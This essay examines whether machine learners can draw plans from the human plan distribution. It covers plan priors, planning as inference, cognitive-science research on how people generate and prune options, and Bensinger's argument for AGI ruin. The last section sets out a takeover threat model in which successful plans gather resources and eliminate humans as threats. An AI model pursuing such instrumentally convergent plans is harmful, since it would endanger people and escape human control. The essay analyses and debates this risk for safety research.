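# Whether machine learners can sample plans from the distribution that shapes human planning

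## What it means to draw a plan from a distribution

A plan is a sequence of actions meant to bring about some state of the world. Almost any goal has far more possible plans than anyone thinks of. A person who wants to get from Lyon to Turin thinks of taking the train, driving or perhaps taking a coach, but rarely of walking over the Alps and never of buying a railway company. If enough people were given the same problem, some plans would come up often, some rarely and most not at all. Those frequencies form a probability distribution over plans, which human biology and culture do much to shape. Since 2023, people who study the risks of advanced AI have argued over whether a machine that learns from data can draw its plans from that distribution or one close to it.

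The argument began in April 2023, when Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from AI, published *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he meant AI able to do the hard sciences as people do. He imagined drawing a plan at random from all writable plans, "weighted by length", and knowing only that it would achieve some superhumanly ambitious goal. He held that carrying out such a plan would very probably kill everyone. In the comments, Daniel Kokotajlo proposed a rewording, which said that people sample their plans from a distribution with peculiar features that come from biology and culture, and that big neural networks, which lack those features, will sample from a significantly different one. Whether that is true depends on what "distribution" means, and the participants did not always mean the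 same thing by it.

### The vocabulary

Bensinger counts thoughts and written output as actions, along with physical movements. Plans therefore include research proposals and chess players' intended lines, whether or not they would succeed.

A *plan distribution* is the probability with which a planner, given a situation and a goal, produces each possible plan. The planner may be a person, a population or a program. For a language model, which is a neural network that continues text, the distribution exists quite literally. At each step the network gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and the probability of a whole written plan is the product of those numbers:

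P(plan) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Anyone who can read the network's probabilities can compute this. The result depends on the wording of the request and on the "temperature", a setting that concentrates the probability on the most likely tokens when lowered. Researchers can't read probabilities off a person, so they can only give a problem to many people, or to one person many times, and count the answers. The two counts can differ, since people who each give the same answer every time may still give different answers from one another.

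A *prior over plans* is the probability a planner gives each plan before considering whether it would succeed. A *simplicity prior* gives shorter or simpler plans higher probability. In the usual version, each extra bit of length halves a plan's probability, so a plan of n bits gets weight 2^(-n). *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020) describes earlier work in plan recognition, the study of inferring what someone is trying to do from their actions so far, that gives longer plans exponentially decreasing probability. However, a plan's length depends on the language used to describe it. "Take the train" is three words in English but a very long set of instructions in a language without words for trains, tickets or stations. Each language therefore gives a different simplicity prior, and a language that developed around human purposes will make human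 plans short.

*Inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to one solution rather than others that fit its data equally well. Given the numbers 1, 2, 4, one learner continues with 8, by doubling, and another with 7, by adding one more each time. Inductive bias is different from a prior over plans, but the two are easy to confuse because people describe both as a preference for simplicity. An inductive bias towards simple networks acts on the network that makes the plans, and a simple network can make long and intricate plans. One commenter in the same discussion thought this was the important difference for judging how human a machine's thinking is.

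A neural network turns input into output using many adjustable numbers, called weights. *Gradient descent* is the usual way to set them. It measures the network's error on some examples, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower that error, moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this a very large number of times.

*Pretraining*, the first stage in making a language model, uses gradient descent to train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of human text. Much of that text consists of people's plans or accounts of what they did. In *reinforcement learning*, the system acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely, even if nobody has ever taken them before.

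### Conditioning on success

Suppose a planner draws plans from its prior and keeps only those that would work. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the plans it keeps:

P(plan | success) ∝ P(plan) × P(success | plan)

The first factor on the right is the prior, and the second is the probability that carrying out the plan reaches the goal. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Each plan's probability is the product of its two factors divided by the sum of these products over all plans, so the probabilities add up to one.

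The second factor depends on both the plan and the goal. *Probabilistic Reasoning about Actions in Nonmonotonic Causal Theories* (2012) calls it "goodness" and gives the example of a three-step plan (go to b, pick up, go to c) that has a goodness of 0.885 for one goal. The same plan has a goodness of 0 for the goal of getting one particular object to c, because the pick-up might take the other object and the model assigns no probabilities to which object is taken.

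The choice of prior can change which plan is more likely to be drawn. Suppose there are only two plans. Plan A is 10 bits long and succeeds with probability 0.1. Plan B is 12 bits long and succeeds with probability 0.9. Under the simplicity prior, A's weight is 2^(-10) × 0.1, or about 0.000098, and B's is 2^(-12) × 0.9, or about 0.000220, so B has about 69% of the total. Under an invented "human" prior, A comes to mind 999 times in a thousand and B once. A's weight is then 0.999 × 0.1 = 0.0999 and B's is 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, so A has about 99% of the total.

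| Prior | A before | B before | A given success | B given success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^(-length) | 80% | 20% | 31% | 69% |
| "Human" | 99.9% | 0.1% | 99.1% | 0.9% |

Both rows have the same goal and the same chances of success, so the difference in results comes from the prior. B is nine times as likely as A to succeed, which gives it an advantage of log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits. The simplicity prior favors A by two bits, so B ends up more probable, but the human prior favors A by about ten bits, so A remains more probable.

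A hard enough goal can outweigh the prior. If the goal is so much harder that A succeeds once in ten thousand tries while B still succeeds nine times in ten, B gets about 90% even under the human prior. The harder the goal, the more a requirement of success can pull two planners with different priors towards the same plans, provided that neither gives those plans a probability of zero. Bensinger's thought experiment concerns extremely difficult goals, so the example does not count against him. But it does show that "a random plan that succeeds" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies the prior. Quintin Pope, one of his critics, made the same complaint in the discussion, arguing that any procedure for generating plans or training a network fits that description under some prior.

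The formula is a version of planning as inference, an established approach in AI research. In its simplest form, as *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) presents it, one fixes the starting and goal states and infers the actions in between. *Sophisticated Policies from Epistemic Priors* (2026) combines a prior over sequences of control actions with a second distribution over preferred outcomes, which works as a soft goal. Success can also be a matter of degree. The common method, according to *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021), gives each policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation that may arise, and it suits an uncertain world better than a fixed list of steps. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) accordingly defines the whole distribution over policies, with peaks at those with the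 highest expected return. The A/B example would work the same way with policies in place of plans.

Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (*What type of inference is planning?*, 2024) found that researchers use "planning as inference" for several different calculations, and that the established ones are adequate only where chance plays a small part. Some keep the whole distribution over plans, and others return a single best plan. In the first row of the table, a planner that samples returns B about seven times in ten, while one that always takes the most probable plan returns B every time. They also note in a footnote that their basic model contains no prior over actions, so someone has to add one, and a uniform prior is one choice. With equal priors on the plans, B would get 90%, so treating all plans alike is no more neutral than the other options.

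The formula also fits people imperfectly, because it describes a planner that weighs every plan, and nobody does that. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* criticises the standard models for leaving out the difficulty of planning, and treats people as planners who search a little, act, and search again. A person's "prior" therefore partly reflects which options came to mind and which lines of thought they dropped early.

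### Measuring the distance between two planners

To say that a machine's plans are "significantly different" from people's, one needs a measure of difference. Frank, Paredes and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in Planning Algorithms*, offer one that needs only a small change. Take a planning problem with a finite set S of solutions. Let P₀ be the uniform distribution, which gives each solution the probability 1/|S|, and let Pᵢ(s) be the probability that planner i returns solution s. With Δ as some measure of distance between distributions, the planner has *plan bias* if

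Δ(P₀, Pᵢ) > 0.

Calling a planner biased is not a criticism. A planner that always returns the same answer to a problem is biased if that problem has more than one solution. The one unbiased method they describe lists every solution and picks one at random, which takes exponential time. So any practical planner, including a person, can be expected to favour some solutions over others.

Such favouritism can arise unintentionally. *Planning Bias* (Paredes, Frank and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with A*, a standard search algorithm that always extends the route with the lowest sum of distance covered and estimated distance to go. Two three-step routes from start to goal differ only in their first stop. The true remaining distance from either stop is 2, but the algorithm estimates 0.5 for one and 1.75 for the other. A* follows the route with the worse estimate because its sum is lower,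 reaches the point where the routes meet, and later discards the other route as a duplicate. It never returns that other route, though it is just as short, even if it breaks ties at random.

To compare a machine with people, one puts the human distribution where the uniform one stood and asks how large Δ(P_human, P_machine) is. Paredes and colleagues already suggest relative entropy for comparing two algorithms. Another name for it is KL divergence:

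KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) × log₂ (P(s) / Q(s))

The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. For the table above, with the "human" row as P and the simplicity row as Q, it is about 1.6 bits. Swapping the rows gives about 3.8 bits, because the measure is not symmetric. It becomes large when Q gives very little probability to a plan that is common under P, and infinite if Q gives such a plan no probability.

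The change also removes the need for a finite solution set. Paredes and colleagues note that their definition assumes one, since there is no proper uniform distribution over infinitely many plans, and a problem has infinitely many whenever a plan can repeat a loop before reaching the goal. Comparing two actual planners does not require a uniform distribution. The comparison can also include failed plans, which people often produce but the original definition excludes.

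Counting plans is the harder problem because two people almost never write the same plan word for word, so a comparison of exact texts would find everyone infinitely far from everyone else. Frank and colleagues propose comparing properties of plans instead, such as cost, side effects or the resources a plan uses up. Grouping plans this way can only reduce the KL divergence or leave it unchanged, so the choice of property matters a great deal. For example, a machine's plans might match people's in number of steps but differ in how often they involve deceiving someone, and an experiment that recorded only the steps would show a close match.

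Samples also have to be large. Frank and colleagues report that even checking an unknown distribution against a known one takes a number of samples that grows with the square root of the number of solutions. Open-ended goals have too many solutions to count, and the human distribution is itself known only from samples.

### Three questions that the debate runs together

People who claim that machines can or cannot sample plans as humans do may be answering any of three questions, and evidence on one often does little to settle the others.

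It is almost trivially true that a language model can produce human plans. The standard way of turning a network's output into probabilities never gives any token a probability of exactly zero, so every plan that anyone could write down has some chance of appearing. That chance may be so small that nobody would ever see the plan. A useful test therefore checks whether human plans appear within a realistic number of tries.

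The distances above measure whether the machine produces each plan about as often as humans do, which is also what Kokotajlo's rewording is about. A machine can be capable of producing human plans and still get their frequencies badly wrong. If nine people in ten would ask a colleague for help and the machine proposes this once in a thousand attempts, its distribution is far from the human one even though it can produce the human plan.

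Two planners can produce the same distribution of plans by entirely different processes. A program that samples from a table of masters' recorded chess openings, for example, plays each first move at the rate masters played it, without any reasoning about chess. The difference shows once the game reaches a position that isn't in the table. Process matters mainly because it determines what a planner does in situations where nobody has yet compared it with people. Much of the 2023 exchange concerned process, in particular whether networks and brains form the same internal representations. Even a firm answer would not establish how often people make each plan, since two people with similar brains and knowledge can want different things and plan accordingly.

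None of the three addresses whether the plans are safe. People plan frauds and wars, and a machine that matched the human distribution perfectly would plan them too, at the human rate. It might also make far more plans than any person. If one human plan in ten thousand did serious harm, a perfect copy that made a million plans a day would produce a hundred harmful ones. An unfamiliar plan can also be harmless. The route that A* picks reflects a quirk no traveller shares, but it leads to the same place in the same number of steps. In the discussion of Bensinger's post, even the commenter who argued hardest that language models think like people granted that this would not make them safe, since people are clearly not aligned with one another by default.

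## How biology and culture narrow the plans people consider

A person who makes N decisions in a row, with K options each time, has K^N possible sequences to choose from. Six decisions with ten options each give a million. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) reviews what psychologists have learned about how people plan when there are so many possibilities. It describes brain recordings in which people simulate a plan at about 800 milliseconds per step, which is probably close to what conscious planning feels like. At that speed, it would take about ten days to visit every situation in the million sequences once. The recordings also show a faster kind of simulation, with as little as 40 milliseconds between steps, but even that would take twelve hours, far longer than people spend on everyday decisions such as what to cook.

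Psychologists usually picture the possible sequences of actions as a tree. The present situation is the root, each option is a branch, and every branch divides again at the next decision. People leave nearly all of this tree unexplored, either because a branch never comes to mind or because they give up on it partway.

### What comes to mind

Most research on decisions starts after people already have options to choose from. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, noted that experimenters usually supply the options, so psychologists knew little about how people come up with their own.

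People might think of whatever is common, or of whatever is good. *What Comes to Mind?* (Bear, Samantha Bensinger and colleagues, 2018) tested both ideas with an invented hobby, "flubbing". Four hundred people read how many minutes each of 100 others had flubbed in the past week, along with a health grade from A+ to D-. Half of the participants learned that doctors recommend flubbing as much as possible, and the other half that more than a few minutes a week is dangerous. The experimenters then asked, without warning, for the first number of minutes that came to mind. The answers averaged about 60 when flubbing was healthy and 34 when it was not. Participants' estimates of the average they had seen were much closer together, at about 49 and 41.

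Bear and colleagues then compared two ways of combining frequency with goodness. If the mind adds them, an amount can come to mind by being very common or very good. If it multiplies them, an amount needs both:

P(x comes to mind) ∝ frequency(x) × goodness(x)

Multiplying how common an amount was by how good it was fitted the answers far better than adding the two, although the sum had two more adjustable parameters. In the group for whom flubbing was healthy, most amounts lay around 45 minutes. Sixty minutes was about 60% as common as 45, but its fitted goodness was more than twice as high (0.23 against 0.10), so by the product it was about 1.4 times as likely to come to mind.

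Any extra information might have had this effect, whether or not it concerned goodness. In a follow-up with 101 people, Bear and colleagues therefore told some participants the altitude at which each person had flubbed and told the others how healthy the amount was. The first number to come to mind averaged 41 minutes among those given altitudes and 35 among those given warnings about health. The sample was small and the difference modest, but it was in the expected direction.

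In *How we know what not to think*, Phillips, Morris and Cushman (2019) reviewed research across the cognitive sciences and similarly concluded that the actions people consider by default are both likely and generally valuable. An action that is generally valuable can still be useless in a particular situation.

Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2021), in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value*, distinguished two kinds of value. A *cached* value is a remembered average of how well an action has worked across many situations, such as "steak is good". A *context-specific* value comes from thinking about the present situation, such as "steak is a bad choice tonight because the guest is a vegetarian". The brain's dopamine circuits can supply a cached value with almost no effort, but working out a context-specific one takes time. They proposed that people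 use cached values to call up a few candidate actions and context-specific values to choose among them.

Their first experiment tested this by asking 202 people, recruited on an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to imagine having just had dental surgery. The doctor had forbidden food that was moist, contained seeds or needed much chewing. Participants had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for themselves. Immediately afterwards, they listed up to eight foods that had come to mind, including any they had rejected at once. They then rated each food from 1 to 7 twice, once for how good it would be under the doctor's restrictions and once for how much they liked it in general. The restrictions were odd enough that the two ratings were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.07).

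Morris and colleagues analysed 185 participants after excluding people who skipped a rating or gave every food the same one. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability after surgery, 49% scored above the midpoint and 33% below, so a third were poor answers to the question. When both ratings entered one statistical model, general liking predicted whether a food came to mind about three times as strongly as suitability did (standardised coefficients of 0.47 and 0.16). By contrast, 85% of the foods people finally chose were above the midpoint for suitability and about 3% were below, and general liking did not make a food more likely to be chosen.

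So the human prior over plans already contains an estimate of what works, averaged over past situations. People correct that estimate only for the few plans they consider. A plan that has rarely worked before is unlikely to be among them, even when it would be best.

Frequency and value are hard to separate because people mostly eat what they like. Morris and colleagues repeated the dinner experiment with an extra question about how often people ate each food, and general liking again had the largest effect, well ahead of frequency (0.34 against 0.12). By contrast, in the first experiment by Bear and colleagues, which used 40 everyday quantities such as hours of television a day, what people thought average predicted the first number to come to mind much better than what they thought ideal. The task may explain the difference, since people choosing a dinner have more reason to think of good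 options than the participants in Bear's experiment, who had nothing to decide.

Good options tend to come to mind even when people are looking for bad ones. Morris and colleagues asked some people which meal they would most want and others which they would least want. People looking for a bad meal thought of foods they liked more than six times as often as people looking for a good meal thought of foods they disliked. Part of this difference may be only because people know more foods they like than foods they dislike. Another version of the experiment avoided this problem by using the names of the months, which participants had learned to associate with different rewards. The results pointed the same way, but were significant in only one of the two batches of data.

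Learning that something is good may do more to bring it to mind than learning that something is bad does to keep it out. Morris and colleagues found that when the months brought gains, people later thought more often of the ones that had paid well, even when this did not help them answer the question. When the months brought only losses, they found no clear effect of the size of the loss. *The Development of the "First Thing That Comes to Mind"* (2025) reports something similar in children and adults. Information about what is ideal changed what came to mind first at every age, but information that focused on the negative had no such effect in any age group.

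Searching this way can be sensible even though it misses good options. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Looking up a cached value took no time, evaluating an action in context took 1 unit, and performing an action took 25. An agent that evaluated every action would choose the best one but have time to act only once. An agent that relied only on cached values could act 41 times, but often badly. Unless the situation never changed, agents earned the most by evaluating between 2 and 12 of the actions with the highest cached values. Real participants usually reported considering between 2 and 4. In *Evidence for Dynamic Consideration Set Construction in Open-Ended Problems*, Nelle and Cushman (2022) argue that people build the list of options as they go, so they don't have to settle on it in advance.

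*Similar failures of consideration arise in human and machine planning* (Zhang, Langenkamp and colleagues, 2025) turns this account into a program and compares it with people in a game. The player has five moves to push cargo onto targets on a grid while a train crosses it. A collision stops the train and loses the player points, and a switch can divert the train. After 60 practice rounds, players faced two kinds of problem that the practice had not included. In switching problems, the best answer was to divert the train away from valuable cargo and into less valuable cargo. In pushing problems, it was to push less valuable cargo in front of the train before it reached the valuable piece. The possible outcomes were equally good in both, yet people solved 94.5% of the switching problems and only 62.5% of the pushing problems. Once they had solved one pushing problem, they became about 13%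 more likely to solve the next ones, which suggests that the idea had not occurred to them before.

A second experiment added time pressure. People who had to finish within seven seconds solved 37% of the pushing problems, while people who had to wait seven seconds before their first move solved 60%. If people had been unwilling to sacrifice cargo, or had misunderstood the scoring, extra time should not have helped so much.

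The program has two parts. A neural network learns from 200,000 practice grids how valuable each move tends to be, and a simulator then tries sequences of moves, starting with those the network values highly. With only a few simulations, the program failed on the same pushing problems as people. Zhang and colleagues traced these failures to the values the network assigned. The simulator rarely tried the push because the network had valued it too low. It tried the sacrificial switch early, because the network had valued that too high, and found that it was still the best move. Without the network, the program no longer did especially badly on pushing problems. The two parts together also fitted people's choices better than either alone, although the simulator alone came much closer than the network alone.

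The program's behavior only partly matched people's. Practice on ordinary grids made the program worse at pushing problems but didn't make people worse. A bigger problem for the theory is that people with no practice and only seven seconds solved 16% of the pushing problems, compared with 53% of the switching ones. Most of that gap must therefore have existed before the experiment, presumably because people spend their lives keeping things out of the way of moving vehicles. The program had neither that experience nor human biology, yet it developed a similar blind spot from a history of which moves had been rewarded. This gives some support to the view that a shared history can produce shared omissions, at least in a five-move game that the researchers designed to bring them out.

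### What people drop while thinking ahead

Once a person has thought of a few first moves, they can think through what might follow each one. Researchers have several models of how people keep this manageable, and the models differ on which demand of planning limits people most.

Kuperwajs and colleagues describe experiments in which people navigated a network of situations by choosing between two moves at each point. Every move gained or lost money, and the best route often required a large early loss to reach a larger gain. People followed several branches but stopped exploring those that looked unpromising, which psychologists call pruning. Quentin Huys and colleagues, in *Bonsai trees in your head* (2012), attributed pruning to the Pavlovian system, the part of the mind that automatically avoids harm. Their participants tended to stop thinking about a sequence as soon as it contained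 a large loss, even when stopping was a costly mistake.

A person has to choose between two routes. Route X loses 70 points and then gains 140, for a total of 70. Route Y gains 20 points twice, for a total of 40. Someone who looks to the end of both routes picks X, but someone who prunes, which here means they stop following a route when they reach a large loss, never sees the 140-point gain and picks Y. Planning is limited here by the number of branches a person would have to follow. Pruning reduces that effort, but it also makes plans with an early sacrifice rarer than their totals justify.

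In the *plan-until-habit* model, which Mehdi Keramati and colleagues developed, time limits how far people plan. Looking further ahead gives a more accurate answer but takes longer, so a person simulates up to some depth and then estimates the rest from the habitual value of the situation they have reached. Suppose situations like the one after X's loss have usually been worth 60 points, and situations like the one after Y's first gain have usually been worth 15. A planner who looks one step ahead values X at -70 + 60 = -10 and Y at 35, and so chooses Y. With one more step, the same planner would choose X. The model therefore predicts that a person's plan will depend on how much time they take. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, it also reproduces the way time pressure shortens planning and the way people gradually shift from planning to habit as a task becomes familiar.

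*Planning as inference*, the method from section 1 that starts from success and infers the actions, is also a theory of how people plan. In one test, participants ranked some items by desirability and then made a series of choices that led through a tree of those items. Their behaviour fitted a model in which noisy evidence builds up for all the paths at once until one path reaches a threshold. The noise limits the planner, because waiting for more evidence makes an error less likely but takes longer. It also means the model produces a distribution over paths, since two paths of nearly equal value will each be chosen some of the time.

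*Resource-rational* models use the mental operations available to a person, and the time and effort each one takes, to calculate when further thinking is worthwhile. Suppose someone knows that Y is worth 40 and believes there is a 30% chance that X is worth 70, and otherwise that it is worth less than Y. Looking into X has a 0.3 chance of improving the result by 30 points, an average gain of 9 points. It is worth doing if the time and effort are equivalent to losing 5 points, but not 10. Frederick Callaway and colleagues (2022) tested such a model with a task in which people click to uncover rewards hidden in a tree, so each click reveals one step of their planning.

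Pruning also fits this last approach, as a way for a sensible planner to save effort. It could instead be a reflex, and the two explanations predict different behaviour when the stakes rise. A planner who is saving effort should look past a large loss if enough money might lie behind it, but a reflex would still get in the way. The experiments by Huys and colleagues support the reflex explanation. Large records of online chess games support the effort-saving one, since players spend more time on positions where thinking brings a greater benefit, and stronger players do so more than weaker ones. People may well do both. Kuperwajs and colleagues also ask how best to search if the main limit is a small working memory, rather than a fixed amount of effort per step, and leave the question open.

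Planners with limited capacity must also choose between considering many options and following a few of them far. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite calculations showing that planners in a large decision tree should usually consider only a few options at each level, which leaves capacity to reach deeper levels. In one experiment, people traced a path through discs of different sizes as the discs scrolled down a touchscreen, and larger discs earned more. Under pressure, they preferred to look less far ahead or recalculate less often rather than calculate less precisely.

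People also narrow their options before they start searching for a plan. They divide a problem into subtasks and simplify their picture of it, keeping the details that seem useful for a solution. They can't take into account a detail they have left out. For example, someone who thinks of a journey as a choice among trains will search the timetables thoroughly and never consider the coach.

### Actions that seem impossible because they are wrong

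Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, studied what people assume is possible when they don't stop to reflect. Participants read short stories about someone with a problem, such as a car that breaks down on the way to the airport, and judged whether various actions were possible. Under time pressure, they more often judged immoral actions impossible. They did the same for irrational actions, though less often. Given time, people recognise that the driver could steal another car. Young children confuse immorality and impossibility more openly, and may say that it is impossible to steal and immoral to float in the air.

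Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, replicated the result and found that the effect depends on how immoral the action is. They included stories about war because war has different rules, which permit killing combatants but not civilians. The entry in FORRT's replication database, *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*, lists theirs as the only attempt so far.

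People may filter out immoral plans before they evaluate them. TheScienceBreaker's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, a plain-language account of the research, suggests that this filter would be useful because immoral actions are seldom good solutions, so somebody who ignores them loses little and has far fewer options to think about. But the experiments don't observe the filter directly. The experimenters presented participants with the immoral action and asked about it, whereas a person who makes a plan has to come up with the action unaided. A quick "impossible" might mean that the mind excludes such actions from planning, or only that people in a hurry use the word loosely to reject something they would never do.

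The train game suggests a simpler explanation for such a filter, because people overlooked the sacrificial push even though nobody thinks it is wrong to damage imaginary cargo. If theft has usually gone badly or brought disapproval, its cached value will be low and it will rarely come to mind, even without a separate moral mechanism. Zhang and colleagues suggest that similar mechanisms may contribute to moral judgment, but say this needs further study. Whatever its origin, the filter is incomplete, because people with enough time or a strong enough motive do think of crimes.

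### Plans copied from other people

If people think first of what is common and good, they have to learn from others which things those are. Participants in the flubbing experiment had never flubbed. They learned the frequencies from 100 strangers and the values from doctors, and within minutes this second-hand information determined what came to mind. People also learn much of what they know about careers, marriage or buying a house from others.

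Children copy more than they need to. Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees and three- and four-year-old children how to use a stick to get a reward out of a box, and included some steps that did nothing. With an opaque box, both species copied the useless steps. With a transparent box, where those steps visibly did nothing, the chimpanzees tended to leave them out but the children kept copying them. Psychologists call this over-imitation. The children may have believed the steps were necessary, or thought the adult wanted things done that way. Either way, they produced a plan they would not have reached by reasoning about the box.

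Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that copying of this sort is often wiser than it looks. In parts of the Amazon, people eat bitter manioc, a root containing cyanide compounds. They scrape, grate and wash it, boil the liquid and leave the solids to stand for days before baking them. The whole procedure removes the poison, but a cook who tried to improve it by dropping steps with no visible purpose would slowly poison the family without noticing anything wrong, because the harm builds up over years. In Henrich's view, many generations of small changes and selective copying produced a plan that no single cook could have designed.

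Imitating whoever is most successful or most respected also takes very little computation, whereas working out what someone wants and believes from their behaviour takes a lot. The preprint *Reasoning from social information enables efficient human intelligence* explores whether the use of social information explains how people learn from so much less data than artificial systems require.

Elias Schmied takes the idea much further in *Social agency*, an essay he wrote in January 2023 and published with additions in 2026. He suggests that long-term planning is "a bunch of superficial, distinct, socially learned behaviors" with no general ability behind them. For example, he thinks a teenager who is about to finish school starts to look at universities because that is what people do at that age, or because it suits the kind of person they want to be, even though this resembles the pursuit of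 a distant goal.

His main argument starts from the difficulty of learning from delayed feedback. To learn from experience that an action brings about a result years later, a brain would have to pick that action out from everything else that happened in between. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the temporal credit assignment problem, and Schmied doubts that brains solve it over long periods. He thinks cultures solve it for them. People who follow successful patterns of behaviour gain status, others copy them, and after many generations the patterns in circulation look as though someone had designed them to reach goals. On this account, the human plan distribution consists mostly of stories about what a person like oneself does next.

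This claim has little support, since Schmied relies largely on introspection and says he barely knows the relevant fields. He also qualifies it considerably, accepting that people can build some general planning out of the social material. They can, for example, imagine how a dream job would feel and work backwards from it, filling in the rest with familiar stories.

### The case for general reasoning

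The opposite view is that people mostly reason from ends to means, and that culture supplies facts and examples for them to reason with. One reader replied to Schmied that a person locked in a room with a pack of cards and the rules of solitaire would get better at the game without anyone to copy. Schmied agreed and said that quick feedback makes this kind of learning possible. Another reader described how he got a visa for the United Kingdom. He worked out which visa suited him, where he had to be and when, and therefore what day he needed to graduate. He estimated his chances from other people's accounts of their applications, and wrote his own application to suit officials who, he believed, judge by fixed criteria.

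Schmied answered that the reader's knowledge of visas and his habit of preparing thoroughly had social origins. That is probably true, but it doesn't explain the plan. Nobody could have shown the reader a plan with his particular dates, supervisor and travel arrangements, so he had to combine what he had learned from others himself. Defenders of general reasoning use "planning" to mean this kind of combining to reach a chosen end. One of them thought the general part might be only a few habits, such as checking one's own reasoning for mistakes, and that even these might come from teachers.

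Laboratory studies support at least some general ability to plan. In the two-step task, which Kuperwajs and colleagues call perhaps the most influential in the field, a participant's first choice usually leads to one second choice but occasionally to another, and the second choice may earn money. If the money follows one of the rare transitions, someone who simply repeats rewarded choices will make the same first choice again. Someone who understands the task will switch, because the other first choice leads more often to the place where the money was. People show a mixture of both patterns. This evidence has become less clear since the original study, because more elaborate forms of habit learning can produce choices that look like planning, and a planner who misunderstands the task can appear to act from habit.

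Animals also help separate biology from culture, because they have far less culture than people. Edward Tolman found that rats that had explored a maze freely could later use what they had learned to take efficient routes to a goal. When a rat pauses at a junction, activity in its hippocampus, a brain region that represents places, sweeps ahead along the paths it might take, and these sweeps correspond closely to where it goes next. So some ability to look ahead is older than human culture, and it shapes the options people everywhere consider.

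Evidence from people with brain damage suggests that biology also contributes to the earlier step of generating options. Morris and colleagues cite a study in which patients with damage to a region important for storing values had trouble generating options for real-world problems. This fits the idea that value helps bring options to mind, although the damage could also have impaired other abilities the problems require.

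Schmied's view and the evidence for general reasoning conflict less than they seem to. The evidence comes from mazes, card games and two-step tasks, which take seconds or minutes and give quick feedback, and Schmied accepts that people learn without copying under those conditions. The choice of a profession plays out over decades, and few people get to make it twice. The visa application lies in between, and people seem to plan it by arranging publicly available parts in their own way. If that is typical of long plans, much of the distribution of human plans depends on which parts a culture makes available, and individual reasoning adds variety in how people combine them.

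### Putting the stages together

One could try to build a human plan distribution from these pieces. For a person who considers some plans and carries out one of them,

P(plan) = P(it comes to mind) × P(it survives the search | it comes to mind) × P(the person chooses it | it survives)

The experiments estimate parts of this product, but for different people and different problems, so nobody can multiply the estimates together. The dental dinner experiment estimates what comes to mind and what people choose, but not the search, because cooking dinner didn't require participants to think several moves ahead. The pruning experiments study the search with two options at every step, so participants hardly need to think of options themselves.

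Morris and colleagues knew which foods people remembered considering, but not which ones they could have considered and didn't, so they had to make assumptions about the missing foods to estimate the probability of a food coming to mind. Studies of search usually record only people's choices. Researchers fit several models to these choices and keep the one that predicts them best, so an untested model might do better. According to Kuperwajs and colleagues, most of the laboratory tasks are also simple, quick to learn and not very interesting to participants. They know of no theory that describes step by step how people plan, even in chess, which psychologists have studied since the 1940s.

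All 3,972 people in the experiments by Morris and colleagues lived in the United States, and Zhang and colleagues recruited their participants from the same online marketplace. Experiments with such samples can show that past value affects what comes to mind, but not how much the resulting plans would differ in a place where people have learned to value other things. They therefore leave open how much of the narrowing comes from biology and how much from culture.

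Someone who wants only the final distribution could skip the stages and count finished plans, as section 1 described. This would give the frequencies without explaining them, and they would hold only for one question and one population. It would also miss the options that people considered and rejected. In the dental experiment, a count of final choices would have included almost only soft, dry, seedless dinners, and hardly any of the unsuitable favourites that people thought of before choosing.

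## The case that neural networks draw from a different distribution

Bensinger thinks people are optimistic about ambitious plans because the plans they know were weak or came from human brains. He expects AI to remove both protections. With its steps numbered, his argument in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* goes as follows:

1. A random plan, weighted by length and known only to achieve a goal far beyond present human ability, would very probably kill everyone if carried out. Bensinger's example of such a goal is fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a brain on a computer.
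2. People's plans are an exception, because people's values, ways of thinking and abilities overlap heavily.
3. The overlap comes from complicated machinery in the human brain, which nobody can give to an AI simply by raising it like a child.
4. Machine learning is on course to produce planners that, in the ways that matter, are more like a random draw than like people.
5. So once these planners can reach such goals, their plans will probably be lethal unless somebody reproduces the human machinery or finds another way to narrow the plans.

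### Why a random plan would be lethal

The first premise relies on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that the same intermediate steps serve many different goals. Almost any plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers resources and eliminates threats, and Bensinger thinks people are both a resource and a threat. Their bodies, food and air are made of matter that has other uses, and they could build a rival AI with a different plan. A goal as hard as brain emulation also takes so much new knowledge and technology that whoever reached it could do many other dangerous things. He claims only that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal.

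Bensinger thinks the danger lies in the plan itself, so on this view an AI that only recommends plans can still destroy the world through the people who carry them out.

One commenter doubted that lethal plans would dominate the draw, since a plan to take over the world may take longer to describe. If the shortest takeover plan is ten bits longer than the shortest harmless one, it starts with 2^(-10), or about a thousandth, of the harmless plan's weight. Takeover plans could make up for this by being about a thousand times as numerous. Greater reliability would help much less, because a takeover plan that never fails gains only a factor of two over a harmless plan that works half the time. Bensinger gave no estimate of these lengths or numbers, so his "very high probability" is an intuition about them.

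Another commenter agreed that short random plans would be disastrous but thought the argument was circular. This commenter expected that most such plans would amount to running an unknown program on a large computer and following its output, and that the program would be a dangerous AI. Bensinger answered that this only adds a step to the explanation of how the plan kills everyone. The commenter also doubted that reasoning about such strange collections of plans gives good intuitions about real AI systems.

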